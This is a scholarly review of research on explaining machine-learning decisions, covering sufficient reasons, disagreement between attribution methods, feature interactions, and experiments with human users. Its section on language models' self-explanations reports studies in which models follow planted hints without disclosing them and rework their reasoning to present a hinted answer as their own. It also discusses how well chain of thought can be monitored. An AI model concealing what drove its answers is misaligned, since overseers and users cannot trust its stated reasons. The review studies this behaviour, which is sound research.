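One case comes from research on chest X-rays. Networks trained to detect a viral infection did well on held-out images, and explanations correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources, so the markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

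New data exposed that problem but might not expose every problem like it. Oh and Jin imagine that sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, in every hospital that researchers can test. A network that detects positioning and one that detects disease would then make identical predictions on all the available data. To tell them apart, someone would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and would have to know enough about the disease to arrange the test. Even a model that is right about every possible patient could reach its answers through a different process from the one in the body.

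Similarly, a loan applicant whose letter accurately reports that short residence counted against her may infer that moving often makes people worse at repaying loans, but the letter gives no evidence of that. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining a decision and explaining the outcome it tries to predict with the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign correctly explains the trust, whether or not it has anything to do with honesty.

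This gap would remain even if the model were a single line of code and the explanation left nothing out. It resembles the problem that Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitiveness, as when an employer favors applicants who use a certain web browser. A faithful explanation is enough for someone who only wants to know what the lender's model did, but someone who wants to argue that the factor should not have counted also needs evidence about borrowers. The explanation could still help her, since Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses worth testing.

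### Which premises survive

The appeal to selection, Fleisher's defense of idealization, and the counterfactual defense are all objections to premise 4. The appeal to selection shows that the premise does not hold as a general rule, since two factors can fully explain why a lender treated two similar people differently. It fails when many factors are tied and the recipient cannot fill in the rest. Fleisher's defense succeeds where someone has checked how far the simplification holds. The counterfactual defense succeeds for people who want a different decision next time, partly succeeds for those who want to understand the decision, and fails for those who want to contest a decision that has many equally near counterfactuals.

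The double-standard argument refutes none of the four premises. It opposes the demand that machines explain themselves better than people do, and the experiments on self-report suggest that giving reasons can fail for human decisions as well. Oh and Jin do not attack a premise either, and their argument somewhat supports premise 4, because even a faithful reason may not be enough for someone to contest a decision.

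Premise 4 should therefore claim only that, for some decisions and some purposes, an explanation with large gaps does not do what the person needs. That is enough for the conclusion, which requires only one real case. The applicant with 40 tied factors, who suspects that her neighborhood was one of them, would be such a case if a real lender's model worked that way.

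## What measurements on trained models show

A trained model might resemble the committee of 101, where the shortest sufficient reason has 51 factors, or the lender that refuses a 16-year-old because of her age alone. Researchers can measure which it resembles. Most have studied models using public collections of images, text, and court or credit records, rather than the models that lenders run.

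### Sufficient reasons in image networks

For a network that classifies images, a sufficient reason is a set of pixels. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a tool that finds one by the same kind of elimination that cut the committee's 60 yes votes to 51. The tool considers one pixel at a time, starting with those that seem to affect the answer least. A solver checks whether the answer could change if that pixel and all the pixels already removed from the reason varied together. If the solver proves that it could not, the tool removes the pixel. Otherwise, the pixel stays.

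The released pixels may vary only slightly, by up to 5% of the brightness range for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. Even so, the reasons were long. Two later studies, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), used faster methods. The table gives the average number of pixels in a reason.

| Study | Digits (784 pixels) | Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) |
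|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 181 | 357 |
| Bassan and colleagues | 204 | 231 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, fully connected network | 224 | 333 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, convolutional network | 114 | 322 |

In a fully connected network, every pixel feeds into every unit of the first layer, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. On digit images, the convolutional network needed about half as many pixels for the same task.

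These counts depend heavily on how much the other pixels may vary. For one image of a zero, Wu and colleagues found that the network's answer never changes if every pixel may change by only 1%, so the reason contains no pixels. As the permitted change grows, more pixels have to stay fixed. The count measures how easily small changes alter the network's answer, as well as how many pixels the network relies on. Boumazouza and colleagues' averages are higher because they exclude images whose answer no permitted change could alter.

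The counts are also upper limits, because eliminating in a different order might have produced a shorter reason. When Wu and colleagues went through the digits' pixels in random order, the average count rose from 181 to 294. With a quicker solver that sometimes fails to find a proof, it rose to 331.

Nobody knows how the counts would change for large networks, because the proofs take too much computation. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX fails on most image tasks once each hidden layer has 200 neurons. The paper's own method produces explanations as logical formulas, which can each take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with less than one kilobyte for an image of a digit.

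As with the committee, a person may need much less than a proof provides, because the solver also accounts for noise that no camera would produce. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) drops the proof and looks for the smallest region that preserves the network's output when one chosen filling replaces the rest of the image. The regions are small, but they are sufficient only with that filling.

Anchors fall in between because they allow exceptions. Bassan and colleagues checked anchors for 100 images from each of three collections, and only 25% of those for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small color photographs were provably sufficient. Provable sufficiency is a stricter standard than anchors are meant to meet. Wu and colleagues pasted anchors for 100 digits onto other images from the collection. The answer stayed the same on all of the first 10 backgrounds for 85 anchors, and on all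 of 1,000 backgrounds for 37. An anchor that keeps the answer the same on 97% of backgrounds would pass the 10-background test about 74% of the time and almost never pass the 1,000-background test. Many of the anchors that failed may therefore still have been right for nearly every background.

Pixels are also a poor unit for measuring how much a person has to be told. In Wu and colleagues' example of a handwritten 2, the reason includes black background pixels, because white ones there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. Telling someone "it is shaped like a 2" conveys most of this at once. For a credit model with 20 features, a reason can never include more than 20. The measurements show that in some real networks doing a fairly easy task, guaranteeing the answer requires hundreds of features, but they don't provide an estimate for a loan decision.

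### Methods that name different factors

Another approach is to run several attribution methods on the same decision and compare the factors they name. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they often ran into conflicting explanations. Most of them looked at the top five to ten features. The interviews led to six measures:

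- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features that push the output the same way in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
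- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both explanations put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based explanation methods. For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement, the share of positions where two lists have the same word, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two lists drawn at random from 44 words would score about 0.02, so the methods did only a little better than chance on this strict measure. Feature agreement, the share of words that two lists have in common regardless of order, was higher. It was 0.61 for one pair, compared with 0.25 for random lists.

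Their court data had only seven features per defendant, and they compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and a high score is weak evidence that the methods agree. Rank correlation is more informative, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods it was negative for several defendants, which means that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high.

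For the same image network, explanation methods agreed closely on patches of photographs but hardly at all on single pixels. LIME and SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 on patches, while two of the gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 on pixels. Because both the methods and the image units differed, the comparison cannot separate their effects, but the network's complexity alone cannot explain the difference in agreement.

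Methods can disagree about even the simplest model. Suppose a score is 3 × income + 1 × years in the job, in suitable units, and an applicant has an income of 1 and 5 years in the job. The gradient is 3 for income and 1 for years, so income ranks first. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 3 for income and 5 for years, so years rank first. Both rankings are correct, but the first shows which feature matters more per unit, while the second shows which contributed more to this applicant's score. On the court data, Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between these two methods for every model they trained, including logistic regression, which is a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve.

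For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share choices such as the baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also identifies the baseline as a source of conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model, but two methods that agree could still both misdescribe the model.

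The link between complexity and disagreement among explanation methods is weaker than one might expect. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger, and cautiously suggested that it may grow with model complexity. Disagreement was also stronger on the credit data, which had 20 features, than on the court data, which had seven. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because two random rankings of seven features match in one of seven positions on average, while two random rankings of 20 features match in only one of 20.

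*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) varied the complexity of the data. Each additional interaction in the data was associated with a 16.9% fall in agreement between predictions. Agreement between explanations barely varied with the data's complexity. Only correlation between features had a statistically significant effect, and it was small.

The reasons given for a decision can depend as much on the choice of model as on the choice of explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions for different accurate models trained on the same data. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. A lender could give an applicant different reasons depending on which of several accurate models it adopted, even if each set of reasons was faithful to its model.

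### Outputs that depend on few interactions

Studies of language models provide the best evidence against premise 2, because they suggest that a small number of interactions accounts for most of what a model does with a given text. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." They hide some of the words, run the model on what is left, and record how positive the output is. Suppose the scores are as follows when the other words stay visible (these numbers are invented):

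| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 3 |
| "never" only | −3 |
| "fails" only | −3 |
| Neither | 1 |

SHAP would divide the difference between 3 and 1 equally, giving each word +1, as though "never" and "fails" were each words of praise. Kang and colleagues instead break the scores into one term for every set of words:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

Here n is the number of words that can be hidden, S is a set of visible words, f(S) is the score with those words visible, and the sum covers every possible S. F(T) measures how much the score depends on whether an even or odd number of the words in T are visible. In the example, F(T) is −0.5 for each word alone and 2.5 for the pair. Each term's share of the variation in scores is proportional to its square, so the pair accounts for 93% and the two single words together for 7%.

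This share of variation, written R², is the studies' measure of faithfulness. An explanation that scores every word but includes no interactions could reach an R² of only 0.07 here.

A text of 100 words has 2^100 such terms, too many to compute one by one. SPEX instead chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a type of code engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. If only a few terms are large, the pattern of changes in the output identifies the words in each large term. SPEX handles about 1,000 features, while earlier methods for finding interactions handled about 20.

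Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of model runs to about a tenth. They hide words at random, train a collection of decision trees to predict the model's output, and read the interactions off the trees. This works because strong interactions tend to contain interactions among fewer words that also matter. When one word was dropped from a strong interaction, the remaining words also formed a strong interaction more than 80% of the time on average.

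About 200 terms were as faithful as the full set extracted from the trees, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. Some answers needed far fewer. A list of three reasons seems adequate for the answer in one question-answering example with 128 sentences, because the most important three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

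Quanshi Zhang's research group reached a similar conclusion from theory. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* (Ren, Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2024) sets out conditions under which a network must rely on relatively few interactions. One condition is that the network's confidence grows, on average, as more of the input becomes visible.

The number of interactions depends on which kind is counted. Zhang's group counts AND interactions, which take effect only when every word in a set is visible. An effect that needs ten particular words is one AND interaction, but it takes 1,024 of the terms in the formula above. An effect that depends on whether an odd or even number of ten words is visible takes only one of those terms plus a constant, but 1,023 AND interactions. Kang and colleagues also object that calculations with AND interactions can amplify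 small amounts of noise in the model's output. They acknowledge that their own method can fail when a model depends on many interactions, and that reading the interactions by hand can be slow.

R² is also an average over texts with words missing. Hiding words at random leaves between 100 and 156 words of a 256-word review in nearly every trial. An explanation can predict the model's output on these partial reviews and still be inaccurate for the complete review or a slightly edited one, which are the cases that matter to a person asking about a decision.

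More importantly, few interactions do not guarantee a short reason. The 20 light switches involve a single interaction, yet every sufficient reason names all 20. The score of the applicant with 40 tied factors has no interactions, and 40 of about a trillion possible terms reproduce it exactly (an R² of 1), but 40 is still too many for a letter. The 200 terms for a film review are a tiny fraction of those possible, but still far too many for a letter. The findings are good evidence that models do not combine everything with everything, but they are not evidence against dispersal.

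*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard even when each interaction involves at most a fixed number of features.

### Describing a formula in words

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tested more directly whether complicated models need longer explanations. A program fitted formulas to five datasets, and one language model described each formula in words. A second language model tried to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. A description passed if the outputs of the two formulas never differed by more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation on 200 random inputs.

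The descriptions had five levels of detail, and each level was tried only if the one before it failed. The first gave only the overall trend, the second named each term and its direction, the third added relative sizes, the fourth added curves and interactions, and the fifth described every term in full. A description passed in 84% of 250 runs, and the first or second level was enough in 57% of all runs.

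Larger formulas needed more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. Mayrhuber and colleagues measured size in nodes, where the formula x₁ × x₂ has three, one for each variable and one for the multiplication. The formulas had between 3 and 17 nodes, which makes them far smaller than a neural network, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. In four of the five datasets, the required level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. Both language models were copies of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small model from 2024, and a better model might have produced less of this variation.

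The correlation with size leaves out the runs that failed at every level, because they have no required level. Mayrhuber and colleagues attribute some of these failures to formulas too complex for the language model to describe, so leaving them out could hide part of the link. The study measured the detail needed to describe a whole formula, which is closer to a logic-based explanation than to a list of reasons for one decision. It is weak evidence either way, though it does not support the idea that size alone determines how much detail is needed.

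### Factors without a name

Someone can list the main factors behind a decision only if they can identify them. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The networks did this accurately, even on images from other hospitals. The researchers then tested candidate explanations, including body mass index, breast density and the distribution of diseases, and none accounted for the result. The networks could still identify race when the researchers filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes.

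William Lotter later reported, in 2024, that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence such predictions, partly because these settings differ between groups of patients in the original hospital data. So some of the factors the networks used could be named, but were missing from the first list of candidates. This weakens the case as evidence that the networks cannot be explained, but it still shows that even experts who have full access to a model and make a serious effort may not produce a correct list of reasons in time for the person affected.

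### The model or the case

Sufficient reasons for a single network's decisions can vary greatly in length. For Bassan and colleagues' traffic signs, the average was 231 pixels and the standard deviation was 234. Because a count can't be negative, a spread that wide means many reasons were far shorter than average and some were far longer. For digits, the standard deviation was 129 pixels, more than the 111-pixel gap between Boumazouza and colleagues' two types of network. Time limits cut some searches short and probably added to the spread. Even so, knowing which network made a decision is little help in predicting how many pixels it needs.

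*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) examines where explanations of a model's decisions become unstable, as the explanations did for the two applicants on either side of $50,000. Its measure of uncertainty rises when the boundary between outcomes is complicated near a case. In the paper's tests, this uncertainty varied widely across cases classified by the same model.

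The researchers also trained simpler versions of each model by penalizing complexity. Average uncertainty in the explanations fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on credit data and from 0.24 to 0.08 on digits, but barely changed on color photographs. Some of this fall is expected, because the measure is designed to increase with the complexity of the boundary between the model's decisions. Two other measures without this design, which provide a fairer test, mostly stayed flat on data in tables but fell by about two thirds on digits. Simplifying the whole model can therefore make explanations steadier, but doesn't do so reliably. All these measures concern uncertainty in an explanation, not disagreement between explanation methods.

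How much explanation methods disagree also depends on the region a case falls in. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes this disagreement to interactions and dependence between features, and divides the cases into regions where these have little influence. The methods give consistent explanations within such regions, even though the model is unchanged.

A model's complexity therefore seems to limit how many factors a decision can depend on more than it predicts how many a particular decision will depend on. A scorecard with eight factors can use at most eight, while a large network can make some decisions that depend on hundreds of features and others that depend on one. For a particular refusal, a lender would learn more by testing the reasons in the letter than by measuring the model's complexity. It could keep the four named factors as they are, replace the rest with values from other applicants'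 files, and count how often the model still refuses.

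## The reasons language models give for their own answers

When a language model explains its own answer in prose, nothing checks the explanation against the computation behind the answer, as with any free-text rationale. Prose does seem to remove much of the difficulty with short lists. Unlike a letter listing four factors, a model can connect two factors, for example by writing that debt counts against an applicant only if she earns less than $80,000, and it can answer her follow-up questions.

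### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers usually test a model's explanations by adding a factor whose influence they can measure. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors option C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Most studies check the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

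Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran this test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model, they used 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, as if it came from an answer key. All eleven models chose that answer more often with the hint than without it, often without mentioning the hint. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when given no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 3 points.

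A second kind of hint gave the wrong answer as a puzzle, such as (X + D) mod 4. Numbering the letters from A = 0 makes X 23 and D 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which corresponds to option C. With these hints, the rate at which most models used the hint without mentioning it fell to about the level expected by chance. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it almost always worked through the puzzle openly.

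Scott Emmons and colleagues had found the same pattern in Gemini models in 2025. They argued that a model cannot solve a hard enough puzzle in a single pass through its network, so it has to write out the steps where a reader can see them. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Dhoot and colleagues found that models also tended to write out the steps for puzzles they could have solved without doing so. Models may also be less likely to follow a hint once they have had to reason about it, which the experiment cannot rule out.

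The models concealed the simple factor and disclosed the complicated one, whereas the argument from complexity might lead one to expect the opposite. The puzzles were complicated only because they took several steps in a row, so they do not test what makes Taylor's eight-factor case hard to explain, which is that many factors act at once.

Whether a model discloses a hint also depends on the hint's content. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with published weights and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with individual rates between 40% and 90%. They acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key but only 36% of hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation, although a model could report either kind in one sentence.

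These rates are for the chain of thought, but many people read only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 88% of chains of thought and 29% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. The instruction to select exactly one answer may account for part of this gap.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, showing that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or his definition of acknowledgment was broader. Grading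 the same responses with a different procedure also raised his overall rate from 70% to 83%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but every study included models that often left out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network spreads its computation over many components, so any account of it in words has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava gave each model the original question without the hint, plus reasoning that it had written under the hint's influence but that did not mention the hint. The hinted answer became more likely, so the reasoning had carried part of the hint's effect and was not just a justification added afterwards.

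They also generated many explanations for each question. With a small model, gemma-3-4b-it, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor in close to 90% of cases. But a 13% chance of a mention in each explanation would be enough to produce that result, and a person normally reads only one. For hints hidden in metadata, generating more explanations barely helped the small models.

An incomplete explanation is different from an unfaithful one, but it would be strange for a good summary to omit the hint. The two versions of the question differed only in the hint, so under Lipton's rule it is the cause to cite when explaining why the answer changed. Lack of space is also unlikely to explain the omission, since Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

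### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint experiments check whether an explanation mentions one known factor. To compare a whole explanation with the computation behind it, researchers have to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their company, Anthropic.

Researchers asked a language model for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The network had run two calculations in parallel. One added approximate values, near 36 and near 60, to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the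 1, and then add the tens.

The evidence for the two parallel calculations is an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that drove an output. An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside the network, such as one that appears when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is not an input like income. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build a graph:

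1. Single neurons often serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers train a substitute for part of the network. It imitates the layers that process information at each word, using internal features that are easier to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them, of which only a small number are active at any one time.
2. For the prompt under study, they put the substitute into the model and add correction terms for whatever it gets wrong. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, in the pattern it had on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly.
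3. Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one internal feature on another a simple product of its activity and a fixed weight. The researchers can therefore calculate the strength of every link and trace the output back to the prompt.
4. They delete the least influential internal features and links. This typically removes about nine tenths of the points on the graph and reduces the share of the behavior it explains by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.
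5. They change internal features in the original model and check whether its behavior changes as the graph predicts.

The addition features passed a test of the last kind in an unexpected setting, when the model was predicting the year a journal volume was published. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active for volume 36, because the year before the journal's first volume ended in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

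The graphs show what information moved between words but not why it moved, because the method freezes attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The correction terms have no interpretation, and the substitute may use a different mechanism from the original network to produce the right output. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

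A full account of how the model did this sum would be very long, as the argument from complexity suggests, because a graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of links even after the deletions. The model could still have given a short account that was roughly right, such as "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately," but it described a different method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training, in which a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text and learns to add by a separate process.

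### Predicting a model's other answers

An explanation can leave out most of a computation and still help someone anticipate what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much it helps. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two details and guesses what the first model will decide. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

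gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human readers as well as models, also with positive results.

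Some explanations misled the predictors. Depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the stated principle did not explain the decisions, even though an accurate description could have been very short.

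A helpful explanation might contain only common sense about the task, which any capable model could supply. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
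| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was always better than an outsider's, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from general reasoning about the task, like the reasoning that let students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment predict the effect of a passage they had not read. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) makes the similar point that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, an explanation written to sound plausible may also be faithful by coincidence.

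Such an explanation could still help a refused applicant predict her next result, regardless of where its accuracy comes from. It would help her least if the model had decided her case in an unusual way, which is when she would most need an explanation.

### Separating the causes of a false reason

A model's stated reason can be false because the computation has too many parts to summarize, because the model has no access to its own workings, or because training rewarded plausible text. Only the first cause supports Selbst and Barocas's argument. The hint experiments largely rule out that cause when a model fails to mention a hint, since it could report a professor's opinion in one sentence. The experiments alone don't show whether the omission comes from lack of access or from training.

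Researchers can keep the number of factors small by choosing them in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as one shopping for a condo and another for a refrigerator. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as a condo's ceiling height. The training data contained sample choices but not the weights. The researchers used the model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it to report those weights.

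The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54. For the original GPT-4o, without this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense could not explain the result. The researchers then trained the model on accurate reports for half of the characters, which raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. Its decisions still depended on five attributes, so the earlier errors cannot all have come from having too much to summarize. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that training raised the correlation between the influence that models predicted and the actual influence, from near zero to over 0.66.

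Testing whether a model has access to its own internal activity requires comparing it with an outsider given the same information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined two experiments that seemed to show such access. In one, models had predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels just as well from the input words alone.

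In the other experiment, researchers had inserted a concept directly into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected tampering. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four models with published weights often reported tampering in that condition too, which suggests they had detected something unusual rather than a change to their internal activity.

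*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models. However, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. The evidence that models have access to their own computations is therefore stronger for models with special training than for models as released.

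Asking a model whether it noticed a hint may not show whether it did. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, which mentioned the hint in 21% of trials, including those in which it had not changed the answer. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question is leading, and it also prompts the model to reread the text. Models told to look for hints in questions that had none reported hints in 68% of trials.

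*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives better evidence that lack of access is not the only problem. The study inserted sentences into the model's chain of thought, where the model could read them. The insertions changed its answers, but its explanations rarely mentioned them. Qwen3-235B disclosed only 18% of the extreme insertions, although it disclosed plausible ones much more often.

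The effect of training is clearest when researchers compare successive versions of one model. Dhoot and colleagues gave the same 100 questions and simple hints to versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish each stage of its training. After training on example answers, the model concealed the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed one. This rose to 57% after the next stage, which trained the model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. The drop to 51% after the final stage was not statistically significant.

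The transcripts also changed after the preference stage. Before it, the model often wrote that its own calculation supported one option but that it would go with the answer in the tag. Afterward, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer, then present the result as its own. The hint was equally simple throughout, so training must explain the change. These results come from one family of models, and other training methods may have different effects.

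None of three studies found that explanations got worse as models grew, although one might also expect this if complexity were the main cause. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. Young found almost no relationship between size and disclosure, and Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen and Gemma families but not among proprietary models. Larger models are also more capable, which could hide some harm from complexity.

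Plunkett and colleagues' design could test the effect of complexity more directly. Researchers could give the characters 5, 10, 20 or 40 attributes, keep the training otherwise the same, and ask for equally detailed reports. If the reports became less accurate as attributes were added, that would be evidence that the number of factors matters, provided the model had learned the larger sets of weights equally well. The published experiments always used five attributes and added up their contributions, so they don't show how well a model could report the weights of 40 attributes or the interactions between them.

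## Experiments with people who are given reasons

Most experiments on explanations give people a task, such as reading a brain scan, along with an AI's answer. Some participants also see reasons for that answer, and researchers compare how often each group decides correctly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 such studies from 27 articles (XAI is short for explainable AI). People who saw an AI's answer with reasons did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked without AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the answer alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a difference of 0.09, a randomly chosen person who saw reasons would do better than a randomly chosen person who saw only the answer about 52.5% of the time.

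Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated how likely each study was to be biased, for example because it did not explain how it assigned people to groups. The benefit of reasons was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with the lowest. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The benefit was 0.11 for explanations that weight features, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals and anchors combined.

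Individual trials follow the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The second increase was not statistically significant.

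Haag's analysis did not compare simple models with complex ones. It also left out experiments in which people predict what a model will do, a task closer to what an applicant does when she decides what to change before reapplying.

### How much detail people can use

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that added up weighted features. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the model's prediction. The two versions gave the same predictions to the nearest $100,000 for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the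 model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw two weights came closest, and those who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. Even a complete and accurate eight-line description of a linear model was more than many people could use, though the researchers had not planned the comparison involving eight weights in advance.

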